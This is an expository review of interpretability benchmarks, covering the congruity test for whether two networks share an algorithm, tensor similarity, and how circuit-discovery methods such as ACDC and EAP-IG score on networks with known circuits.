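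The label doesn't rule out other algorithms, though. Suppose researchers build the XOR network to compute "only the first" and "only the second", and an interpretability method reports "not both" and "at least one". A benchmark that compares the reported variables with the label would count this as an error, even though the reported variables pass the same interventions. A benchmark that checks only which neurons belong to the circuit would accept the result, because both algorithms use all three neurons. This problem therefore affects scores for locating a circuit less than scores for identifying its variables, but it can still affect both, as the 85 perfect circuits show.

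A fairer procedure would test an unexpected answer before marking it wrong. The method must supply an alignment along with its algorithm, and the benchmark would measure IIA and its strict counterpart, SIIA, on new inputs. An answer that passes would count as a valid alternative. The benchmark must fix the permitted alignments and the level of detail in advance. Otherwise, a method could pass by using an arbitrarily complex alignment or by describing the whole network as one step.

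Researchers can also look for alternatives when they build the family, by testing each network against the rival algorithms as well as its own. In Sun and Toneva's collection, they would test each of the 600 permutation networks against the other five algorithms, intervening on variables small enough to tell the algorithms apart. If a network fits two algorithms, a method that identifies the unintended one may still be correct.

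## Testing whether two networks share an algorithm without naming it

Interchange interventions test a network against an algorithm that someone has already written down. Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without describing it. A researcher makes more implementations from each network and compares the two sets, on the principle that algorithms are equivalent if the same networks implement them.

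The test has two intended uses. If a small language model and a large one share an algorithm for some task, researchers can study the small one and apply the explanation to both. If part of a hard task, such as predicting the next word, relies on the same algorithm as an easier task, they can study the easier task first. They still have to work out the explanation themselves because, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge, knowing that two networks share an algorithm doesn't identify it.

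### The congruity procedure

In their conference slides, Sun and Toneva call two models congruent if we can't reliably tell their representations apart across perturbations. A network's representation is the set of its hidden activations on some collection of inputs. The procedure takes two networks and a number of rounds, *n*. It starts with a count *s* of zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw two implementations, *h*₁ and *h*₁\*, from the first network's family. They can come from SIIT or from altering components that the task doesn't need.
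2. Draw two implementations, *h*₂ and *h*₂\*, from the second network's family.
3. Measure the distance from *h*₁ to its relative *h*₁\* and from *h*₁ to the outsider *h*₂. If the relative is at least as close as the outsider, add 1 to *s*.
4. Do the same from the other side. If *h*₂ is at least as close to *h*₂\* as to *h*₁, add 1 to *s*.

After the last round, the congruity score is

1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

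Each round makes two comparisons, so *s* lies between 0 and 2*n*. If the two families are far apart, the relative is always closer, *s* reaches 2*n* and the score is 0. If both families are the same, the relative is closer about half the time, *s* is near *n* and the score is near 1. With *n* = 10, some possible results are:

| Comparisons in which the relative is closer (*s*, out of 20) | *s*/*n* | Score |
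|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 17 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even identical families rarely score exactly 1, because *s* varies by chance. Each round compares one distance between families with two distances within them. If all three behave like independent draws from the same distribution, a round adds 0, 1 or 2 to *s* with equal probability. The average score is then about 0.8 for 10 rounds and 0.93 for 100. Sun and Toneva don't give the number of rounds in their experiments, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.8 reflects some difference between the families or is what identical families would score on average.

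### How the procedure measures distance

Let *H*₁ be the hidden activations of the first network, with all its layers joined into one long vector for each input, and let *H*₂ be the same for the second. The distance is the larger of two errors:

*d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) = max( min ‖*AH*₁ − *H*₂‖, min ‖*H*₁ − *BH*₂‖ )

The first minimum is over all linear maps *A* with norm at most 1, which never make a vector longer, and the second is over all such maps *B*. The distance is small if such a map can turn each network's activations into the other's. The idea comes from *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, a paper on text encoders by Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues.

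Sun and Toneva use linear maps because regression can estimate them with little computation and because networks are thought to store concepts along directions. For harder tasks, where linear maps may be too simple, they say one can first pass the activations through a fixed function of any complexity and then apply the linear comparison. That makes the method more general, but the result then depends on the choice of function, much as interchange intervention accuracy depends on the permitted alignments.

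This distance is zero between a network and a copy with rotated activations, because a rotation preserves length. If the copy's activations are doubled instead, recovering them from the originals would take a map with a norm of 2, which the distance does not allow. The distance between the two networks therefore equals the size of the original activations, even though both run the same algorithm.

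The small networks that add three numbers show how much this can matter. Network A holds *a*+*b* and *c*, network B holds 2(*a*+*b*) and *c*, and network C holds *a* and *b*+*c*. Suppose the three inputs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is the root mean square over inputs. A map from B to A only has to halve one number, so its error is zero. A map from A to B would have to double *a*+*b*, but the best permitted map leaves it unchanged, which gives an error of √2.

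| Pair | Same algorithm? | Distance between hidden layers | Distance after dividing each network's activations by their overall size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| A and C | No | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Without rescaling, the two implementations of one algorithm are further apart than two networks with different algorithms. Rescaling corrects this order, though the distance between A and B is still not zero. Sun and Toneva don't mention rescaling in their paper, so finding out whether they used it would require checking their released code. Rescaling matters here because their permutation networks differ greatly in width, and wider networks tend to have longer activation vectors. If every family has the same mix of widths, these differences in length add to distances both within and between families, and are more likely to hide a difference between algorithms than to create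 a false one.

The score is also misleading when every network in both families is a rotated copy of the same network. All the distances are then zero. The procedure adds 1 for each tie, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0, as if the algorithms had nothing in common. In practice, rounding errors would break most of the ties, but the score would then depend on those errors.

### Six algorithms for detecting permutations

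The first experiment used the 600 permutation networks. Algorithms 1 to 4 form the sorting group, and 5 and 6 the counting group. Sun and Toneva computed the congruity for each pair of algorithms, with 95% confidence intervals based on 20 bootstrap samples (repeated draws from the results). Congruity was high when both networks had the same algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

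The high scores within an algorithm don't establish Sun and Toneva's conclusion that implementations of one algorithm are approximately equivalent under linear maps. In these comparisons, all four networks in a round come from the same pool of 100, so the choice of which one counts as the relative and which as the outsider is arbitrary. The relative will therefore be closer about half the time, regardless of what the distance measures. Replacing the distance with random numbers would also give a score near 1. Testing the conclusion would require two families built separately for the same algorithm, such as one of shallow networks and one of deep networks.

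If the errors on the two sides don't cancel, a score of 0.01 between algorithms means that the relative was closer in 99.5% of comparisons, and a score of 0.43 means that it was closer in about 79%. SIIT therefore leaves a trace of the reference algorithm, or of something else that differs between the families, that a linear comparison can detect even when the networks differ greatly in width.

Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could also be a graded measure, since algorithms that share a sorting step scored higher than those that don't. But Algorithm 6 has almost zero congruity with the four sorting algorithms, even though it consists mainly of counting smaller numbers, which is also the first step of Tracr's usual sorting program.

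The score is a poor measure of how similar two algorithms are because it depends only on which distance is smaller. If distances within two families are always below 2 and distances between them are always above 2.1, the score is 0. It would still be 0 if the distances between them were above 200. Making both families more varied could raise the score without any change in the algorithms. The difference between 0.43 and 0.01 may therefore reflect how varied the families are as well as how similar the algorithms are.

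### How opposite errors can cancel

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the two families are mixed together, but it can also occur when one family is tight and the other is spread out around it. For example, the first family might be a cluster at the centre of a triangle, with the members of the second at the corners. Each corner is 10 units from the centre and 17.3 from the other corners. A network in the cluster is always closer to another network in the cluster than to a corner, so step 3 adds 1 every time. A network at a corner is always closer to the cluster than to another corner, so step 4 never adds anything. After ten rounds, *s* is 10 + 0 = 10 and the score is 1, even though the families are perfectly distinguishable.

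The formal definition has the same weakness. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the relative is closer on each side, congruity is 1 − |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|. It equals 1 for *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 1/2, as intended, but also for *p*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = 0.

This arrangement is easy to get with long activation vectors. In a space with many dimensions, independent deviations from a centre are nearly at right angles to one another. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the typical distances of members from the centres of their families, and let *D* be the distance between the centres. The three typical distances are then:

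- √2 *r*₁ within the first family;
- √2 *r*₂ within the second family;
- √(*D*² + *r*₁² + *r*₂²) between the families.

With *r*₁ = 1, *r*₂ = 3 and *D* = 2, these are 1.41, 4.24 and 3.74, so the first comparison always favours the relative and the second always favours the outsider. The errors cancel like this whenever *r*₂² − *r*₁² is greater than *D*². If the spreads are equal, however, even a small distance between the centres pushes the score towards 0. Congruity therefore depends as much on whether two families are equally varied as on how far apart they are.

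Reporting *p*₁ and *p*₂ separately would expose the problem. Averaging 1 − |2*p*₁ − 1| and 1 − |2*p*₂ − 1| would avoid it, since the result is 0 in both examples and still 1 when both probabilities are one half. Sun and Toneva report only the combined score. Cancellation can only raise that score, so it can't explain the 0.01, but it could account for part of the 0.43 and for some of the high scores in the next experiment.

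### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second experiment compares GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit, and that Pythia models use a different circuit that is consistent across sizes. Larger models' circuits also had more components even when the algorithm was the same, so a useful test must not mistake a difference in the number of components for a difference in algorithm.

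Sun and Toneva compared the 10 altered versions of each model on 200 sentences. Congruity between the GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while the averages within the two series were 0.73 and 0.92. They took this as evidence that one could interpret Pythia-160M and apply the result to Pythia-2.8B, which has over 15 times as many parameters. However, Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. They tentatively attributed this to a similarity in the heads that copy the right name to the output.

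The result agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but it doesn't show that congruity detected the algorithm. Models in the same series also share training data, a tokeniser and details of their architecture. For example, Pythia encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, while GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. In this experiment, the pairs with the same algorithm were exactly the pairs from the same series, so a measure that detected only the series would have done as well.

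The high scores within a series are also puzzling. Since the versions of a model differ only in the outputs of some heads, one would expect two versions of Pythia-160M to be more alike than a version of Pythia-160M and a version of Pythia-2.8B. If that were always so, *s* would be 2*n* and the score for this pair would be 0. There are at least three possible explanations for the high scores:

- Altering the heads outside the circuit may change the representations so much that two versions of one model are no more alike than two models.
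- Versions of one model may vary more than versions of the other, so that the errors cancel.
- The linear maps may fit almost any pair of models equally well.

The third possibility arises because 200 sentences are few for a regression of this size. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 768 activations at every position, and its 12 layers together have 9,216. If each sentence contributes one vector and these vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can send them exactly to any 200 targets, even random ones. Using all the words of each sentence would give perhaps 3,000 vectors, still fewer than 9,216. The limit on the map's norm reduces this freedom, and testing the map on new sentences would reveal overfitting. Sun and Toneva don't say how they enforced the limit or whether they tested the map on separate sentences.

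### Predicting words and naming parts of speech

In the third experiment, both sides of the comparison come from GPT-2 but perform different tasks. The tasks are ordinary next-token prediction on 100 sentences from the web and naming a word's part of speech from examples, such as completing "tree:noun; run:verb; quick:adverb; fluffy:" with "adjective".

To find the circuit for the second task, Sun and Toneva shuffled the labels in the examples, ran the model on the shuffled version and restored one head's original output at a time. Ten heads in the early and middle layers mattered most. At least four of them also matter for indirect object identification, so some heads in GPT-2 seem to serve many tasks.

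They then compared this circuit with the model's representations when it predicts different kinds of token. They expected tokens that depend mainly on grammar to score higher than tokens that depend on meaning.

| Tokens predicted | Congruity with the part-of-speech task |
|---|---|
| All tokens (the control) | 0.48 |
| Articles; prepositions | No detectable difference from the control |
| Punctuation in general; opening brackets and quotation marks | Higher than the control, small effect |
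| Punctuation that ends a sentence; closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher than the control, medium effect |

The order fits the prediction, but the prediction was loose because Sun and Toneva chose the groups by judgement. They classed articles as dependent on meaning because both "a car" and "the car" are grammatical. Articles could just as well be classed as grammatical, since the model has to predict that a noun phrase is starting. High scores for articles would then also have counted as a success.

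The control value of 0.48 is also hard to interpret, because it is higher than the average of 0.43 among sorting algorithms, which differ only in their later steps. Both sides of the comparison use the same model, so some of the similarity probably comes from shared weights. The distance compares two networks on the same inputs, but these tasks have different inputs, and the paper doesn't explain how it pairs a list of labelled words with an ordinary sentence. These problems make the third experiment the weakest of the three, and better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to testing them.

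### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva support the procedure with three theorems about families. These use two quantities:

- Interpretive compression, κ, is a family's spread, meaning the largest distance between any two members.
- Interpretive equivalence, *d*interp, is how far apart two families are. For every network in either family, find the distance to the nearest network in the other family, and take the largest of these distances. (Mathematicians call this the Hausdorff distance.) Despite the name, a larger value means that the algorithms are less equivalent.

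For example, if one family has networks at 0 and 2 on a line and another has networks at 1 and 7, their spreads are 2 and 6. The families are 5 apart, because the network at 7 is 5 units from the nearest network in the other family, the one at 2.

A family's spread depends on how detailed the reference algorithm is and which alignments are allowed. The spread is zero if the algorithm describes every part of the network and only one alignment is allowed, because then only one network qualifies. It is largest if the algorithm is a single step and any alignment is allowed. Tolerating larger output errors also adds networks to the family. Sun and Toneva say this is why the theorems have no separate term for such errors.

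The first two theorems concern two networks that perform the same task. They rest on these assumptions:

- The networks' outputs differ by less than Δ.
- In the *i*-th network, a linear map with a norm of at most 1 can compute the output from any layer's representation, and another can compute the representation from the output, each with an error below δᵢ.
- The distance between implementations depends only on a measurable part of their activations, which the representation determines with an error below ω.
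- A small change to the first network's activations causes at most a proportional change in its representation. The constant of proportionality is called Lip(ρ₁).
- For the first theorem, at least one implementation of the second algorithm fits the first network's architecture and has a representation of the required quality.

The first theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the families:

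*d*interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + *d*repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here *d*repr is the distance between the two networks' representations. The proof starts from one network in each family. Similar representations imply that these two networks are close, and every other network is at most κ away from the one chosen from its family. The bound is never below κ₁ + κ₂, so it is least useful for varied families, which are the best for testing a method. If each family has a spread of 5, the bound is above 10 even when the representations are identical. Sun and Toneva agree that representations become less informative as the spread grows, and they expect a lot of spread in their own permutation families because the larger networks have many parts that the algorithm doesn't use.

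The second theorem gives a lower bound:

*d*interp ≥ (*d*repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (Lip(ρ₁) + 1)

The theorem is meant to show that very different representations imply different algorithms. But a lemma in the same paper proves, from the same assumptions, that *d*repr is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator of the theorem's lower bound is therefore never positive, so the bound is zero or negative and any distance satisfies it.

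The assumption about linear maps causes this. If every layer is nearly a linear function of the output, two networks with nearly the same outputs must have nearly the same representations, whichever algorithms they run. The assumption is also unrealistic for the permutation task when δ is small. A network that has just sorted ten numbers holds the whole list, and a "yes" or "no" output doesn't contain enough information to recover it.

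The third theorem concerns the procedure itself. Let *p* be the probability that the relative is at least as close as the outsider when the comparison starts from the first family. Then, with *F*₁ and *F*₁\* drawn from the first family and *F*₂ from the second,

*p* ≥ 1 − min over ε > 0 of ( P[*d*repr(*F*₁, *F*₁\*) > κ₁ + ε] + P[*d*repr(*F*₁, *F*₂) < *d*interp − ε] ).

The two probabilities correspond to the two ways a comparison can go wrong. Related networks may have very different representations, or networks from distant families may have similar ones.

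As printed, the theorem sets no upper limit on ε. If ε is larger than every distance involved, both probabilities are zero and *p* must be 1, even for two identical families. Sun and Toneva put *p* at 1/2 for identical families, so the printed theorem can't be right. The argument works if ε is at most (*d*interp − κ₁)/2, because κ₁ + ε is then no larger than *d*interp − ε. With this limit, the theorem applies only when the distance between the families is greater than the spread of the first. It supports the claim that congruity separates such families, provided both kinds of failure are rare.

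The paper also calculates how many implementations one needs to estimate a family's spread. Divide the family into *C* regions of a chosen size, and let *p*min be the probability of drawing a network from the least likely region. To reach every region with probability 1 − *q*, it is enough to draw

*m* ≥ (ln *C* + ln(1/*q*)) / *p*min

networks. With 100 equally likely regions and *q* = 0.05, that is about 760. By this formula, the 10 implementations of each language model would be enough for two equally likely regions, and the 100 networks for each permutation algorithm would be enough for 17. The theorems therefore can't tell us much about the actual experiments, in which nobody measured the spreads, δ or Lip(ρ₁).

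### Does the score reflect the algorithm or the layout?

SIIT usually keeps each step in its original layer, so networks in one family share a layout as well as an algorithm, and networks in different families usually differ in both. Congruity joins all the layers into one vector, so a linear map can use information from any layer. This makes congruity less sensitive to layout than a layer-by-layer comparison, but layout still affects the distance.

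Suppose the representation joins the residual stream after each of four layers into one vector. One network computes a variable in layer 1 and it stays in the stream, so it appears four times in the vector, while another network computes the same variable in layer 3, so it appears only twice. If the variable has a typical size of 1, the four copies have a Euclidean length of 2 and the two copies have a length of about 1.41. A map from the second network to the first that can't lengthen vectors therefore leaves an error of at least 0.59. The networks are some distance apart even if they store the variable along the same direction.

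Researchers could use generated families to separate the two explanations. They could build two families for one algorithm and insert idle layers at different depths, so that the steps occur early in one family and late in the other. If congruity depends on the algorithm, the score should stay near 1. They could also build networks for two different algorithms, with the same depth, width and number of active layers, and check that the score stays low. Sun and Toneva report neither test, and their low score between the sorting and counting groups is consistent with both explanations.

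In a broad class of models, any two that assign the same probabilities to the data have representations that match up to a linear map, provided the data are diverse enough. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* discusses this result and points out that practical models rarely assign exactly equal probabilities. When the result does apply, a linear match may come from equal outputs and reveal little about the algorithm. The permutation families are encouraging because congruity separated many of them even though their outputs were nearly the same.

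A good fit with a trained map can also mislead. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, and many researchers have taken success as a sign that the two networks represent similar information. But Smith, Mannering and Marcu, in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even connected clustered random noise to image classifiers. Congruity is less exposed to this problem because it depends on which of two networks fits better rather than on how well either one fits, but the comparison is uninformative if every network fits almost perfectly. Braun, Grant and Saxe, in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically that similarity of function and similarity of representation don't always occur together, even in deep linear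 networks.

### Comparing weights instead of activations

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid activations altogether. They object that similarity of activations depends on the chosen inputs and on how a network distributes its work across layers. Their measure, tensor similarity, uses only the weights, but it requires networks of a special kind whose layers multiply pairs of linear functions:

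*y* = *D*((*Lx*) ⊙ (*Rx*))

*L*, *R* and *D* are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Such a layer computes a polynomial, so a finite table of coefficients (a tensor) determines its output for every input. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two networks' tensors, after removing differences that can't affect the output. It equals 1 if and only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on all inputs, so doubling the activations doesn't change the similarity.

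Tensor similarity doesn't rely on sample inputs, so it can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to output "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparisons on images without the diamond missed this change, but tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. In a network that learned modular addition, tensor similarity showed that the weights kept reorganising after the network reached perfect accuracy on new inputs.

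However, tensor similarity tests whether two networks compute the same function, which is a weaker condition than running the same algorithm. One network might calculate (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) with a single hidden unit, and another might calculate *x*₁² − *x*₂² with two. The two polynomials are identical, so the similarity is 1. But only the first network computes the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ along the way, so an intervention on that sum has no counterpart in the second. Applying the measure to matching parts of the two networks would reveal such differences, but a researcher would need to know which parts to match.

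## Scoring circuit-discovery methods on networks with known circuits

Congruity compares networks without identifying their algorithms. When researchers know a network's circuit, they can check directly whether a method finds it. Circuit-discovery methods take a network and a task and return the edges that matter for the task. An edge carries the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of another. InterpBench supplies the correct edges for each of its networks, so researchers can compare them with the edges a method returns.

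### From a ranking to a score

Most methods give every edge a number for its importance, and the known circuit labels each edge as right or wrong. Suppose a network has five edges, three of which belong to the circuit:

| Edge | Method's score | In the known circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP to head A | 0.9 | Yes |
| Head A to output | 0.8 | Yes |
| Head B to output | 0.5 | No |
| Input to MLP | 0.3 | Yes |
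| Input to head B | 0.1 | No |

The method's circuit depends on how many edges one keeps. The top two edges include two-thirds of the true circuit and no wrong edges. The top four include the whole circuit and one of the two wrong edges. The ROC curve plots the share of circuit edges found against the share of wrong edges included, at every cut-off. Here its height is 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area under it (AUROC) is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 ≈ 0.83.

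The AUROC is also the fraction of pairs of one circuit edge and one non-circuit edge in which the circuit edge scores higher. The example has six such pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, with the non-circuit edge "head B to output" scoring above the circuit edge "input to MLP". A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

A method can get a high AUROC and still return a useless circuit, because most edges are outside the true circuit and are easy to rank low. In a network with 110 edges, six of them in the circuit, a method could rank six wrong edges above all the correct ones and the other 98 wrong edges below them. Its AUROC would be 98/104 ≈ 0.94, but taking the top six edges as the circuit would give the correct size and no correct edges.

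### How the methods rank edges

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) tests edges one at a time, working from the output back to the input. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from another input, and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Removed edges stay removed during later tests, so the result can depend on the testing order. Raising the threshold removes more edges, and each threshold gives one point on the ROC curve.

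Subnetwork probing learns which heads and MLPs to keep. It attaches an adjustable mask to each one, then trains the masks by gradient descent to preserve the network's output, with a penalty that favors removing heads and MLPs. An edge-level version masks each edge instead.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing an edge without doing the replacement:

score = (value on the source − value on the base) · gradient of the loss on the base

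The gradient is how fast the loss changes as the edge's value changes. A few runs of the network can score every edge, but the estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate. Suppose the output is min(*z*, 1), where *z* is an edge's value, and *z* is 3 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Replacing the base value with the source value lowers the output from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the output is flat at *z* = 3.

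The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. At *z* = 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change in *z* of −3 gives −1.2, close to the true change of −1.

### The comparison on 16 networks

Gupta and colleagues ran the five methods on InterpBench's 16 main networks. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

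| ACDC against | Effect size | Published *p*-value | *p*-value of an unpaired test, worked out from the effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 | About 0.02 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.541 | 0.028 | About 0.7 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | About 0.0001 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | About 0.6 |

ACDC clearly beats node-level subnetwork probing and EAP, but its lead over edge-level probing is doubtful. Although the paper names an unpaired test, the Mann–Whitney U-test, the published *p*-values fit a signed-rank test, which compares two methods network by network. The smallest value in the full set, 0.000031, is what a signed-rank test gives when one method scores higher on all 16 networks. A paired test suits the design because every method ran on the same networks. Its result indicates that ACDC scored slightly but fairly consistently higher than edge-level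 probing, though their scores overlap almost completely. A strict correction for ten pairwise comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and the *p*-value of 0.028 for ACDC against edge-level probing would no longer be significant.

Sixteen networks are too few to tell EAP-IG and ACDC apart, so the test in the last row does not support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks.

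To score node-level subnetwork probing, Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found if the method selects the parts at both ends. If the circuit runs from A to B to C and the method correctly selects all three parts, this rule also counts an edge from A to C that isn't in the circuit. Some of ACDC's advantage over node-level probing may therefore come from this scoring rule, not from a better search.

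Earlier tests had not shown a clear difference between the methods. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, had tested it on a few tasks, mostly with circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found subnetwork probing about as good. InterpBench gave a clearer answer, partly because it has more known circuits and partly because scoring against a hand-found circuit can count a correct edge as wrong.

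ACDC scores lower than every method except EAP on Case 33, a network that checks whether each token has an odd or even number of letters. Gupta and colleagues left the reason for future work. A single MLP can do this task, so the circuit is probably very small, and AUROC is volatile for small circuits. For example, if a method ranks one edge of a two-edge circuit first and the other in the middle of the list, its score is about 0.75.

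### Newer methods on the same benchmark

In 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran all five methods on 16 networks, 15 from InterpBench and one new, and added two more methods. The first, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network, which processes data made up of nodes and edges, on 25 networks with known circuits and then applies it to new networks. This uses the benchmark for training as well as testing. The second adapts PGExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. It trains a small network to score edges using the transformer's weights while preserving the transformer's output.

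| Method | Median AUROC, all cut-offs | Median precision, circuit no larger than the true one | Mean average precision | Mean distance from the full model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.105 |
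| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.138 |

Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, and average precision summarises it over circuits of different sizes. The last column needs no answer key. It measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the whole network's, so lower is better. (The AUROC for Graph Circuit Learning comes from a different configuration than its other scores.)

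Even the best methods make many mistakes when they return a circuit of the correct size. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges. ACDC's median precision is 0.708, so typically about three in ten of the edges it returns are wrong.

The ranking of methods also depends on how one draws the ROC curve. The main evaluation in the 2026 paper uses circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. In a network with 110 edges, the three smallest sizes contain no edges. ACDC's median is slightly below those of both new methods on this coarse curve, but ACDC comes first when the curve uses every available cut-off. Because the ranking changes with this detail, it can't support fine distinctions between methods.

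EAP did much better in this comparison than in the one by Gupta and colleagues. The networks were partly different, and some came from the later version of SIIT. The 2026 paper also used validation networks to decide whether to rank edges by their signed scores or by the absolute values of those scores. Either change could explain the improvement.

Although the benchmark was not designed for this purpose, the last column helps show how well preserving behaviour indicates that a circuit is correct. Researchers rely on this measure for ordinary language models, where the true circuit is unknown. Across the seven methods tested on generated networks, the rank correlation between behaviour and average precision is about 0.7, so behaviour is a useful but imperfect guide. For example, edge-level subnetwork probing ranks second on behaviour but only fourth on average precision, because it trains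 its masks to preserve behaviour and can do so without the known edges.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests CircuitLasso, which finds edges by sparse regression on a network's activations. Its mean number of wrong edges equals that of EAP-IG on 11 of 16 InterpBench networks and differs by at most one edge on the others. Missed edges make up between 72% and 81% of the errors by CircuitLasso, EAP-IG and EAP. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components to 84 InterpBench circuits, so that researchers can also check a language model's explanations of what each component does.

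### One known circuit beside four language models

The best available check on whether scores carry over comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They ran the same methods on ordinary language models and on one SIIT-style network that follows a known circuit for indirect object identification, the name-completion task. For the language models they use faithfulness:

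*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is how much higher a model scores the correct answer than the answer that would be correct on the source input. *N* is the full model, *C* keeps only the circuit's edges, and ∅ keeps none. If *m* is 4 for the full model, −4 with no edges and 2 for the circuit, then *f* = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of *f* and the line *f* = 1 over circuits of all sizes, so 0 is best.

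| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
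| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The most accurate method on the known circuit, EAP-IG between activations, also does well on all four language models. Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods on the known circuit, GPT-2 and Qwen, including three that the table omits. Across these ten, the rank correlation between a method's AUROC on the known circuit and its success on the language model is about 0.65 for Qwen but about zero for GPT-2.

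Two methods account for much of the disagreement. Exact patching measures the true effect of replacing each edge, yet it scores below random on the known circuit and best of all on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone. Its score of 0.28 means that circuit edges tend to rank low, which could happen if replacing them raised *m* and so gave them large negative scores. Information flow routes shows the opposite pattern, with a respectable AUROC of 0.71 on the known circuit but worse than random results on Gemma and Llama. It uses no interventions and looks for similarity between what one component writes and what another reads.

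These figures compare different measures as well as different networks. CMD depends little on how well small circuits perform, because half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the edges. A method whose circuits failed completely with up to 5% of the edges and worked perfectly with 10% or more would have a CMD of only about 0.075. The AUROCs come from a single network, where random scores averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5. Measuring CMD on the known-circuit network too would show how much of the disagreement comes from the change of measure.

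EAP-IG between inputs performs best across all of MIB's tasks, which also include arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient step in MIB's attribution methods with another rule, RelP, and reports good results for edges on Llama 3.1. The evidence for these improvements comes only from model behaviour, not from comparison with known circuits, so we can't yet confirm that the newer methods find the right edges.

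### How ordinary are the networks?

The evidence that SIIT networks resemble ordinary ones, in their weights and in their results under ACDC, is narrow. The weight comparison covers one matrix in the network for one task. The ACDC comparison used networks with the same architecture as the compiled ones, without the spare heads that InterpBench adds. It also measures realism with one of the methods that the benchmark compares. Networks could give similar results under ACDC, which intervenes on edges, and still differ in their gradients, which EAP and subnetwork probing rely on.

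Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks scored 100% on every measure. They suggest the small gradients as a reason for the poor results of EAP and subnetwork probing.

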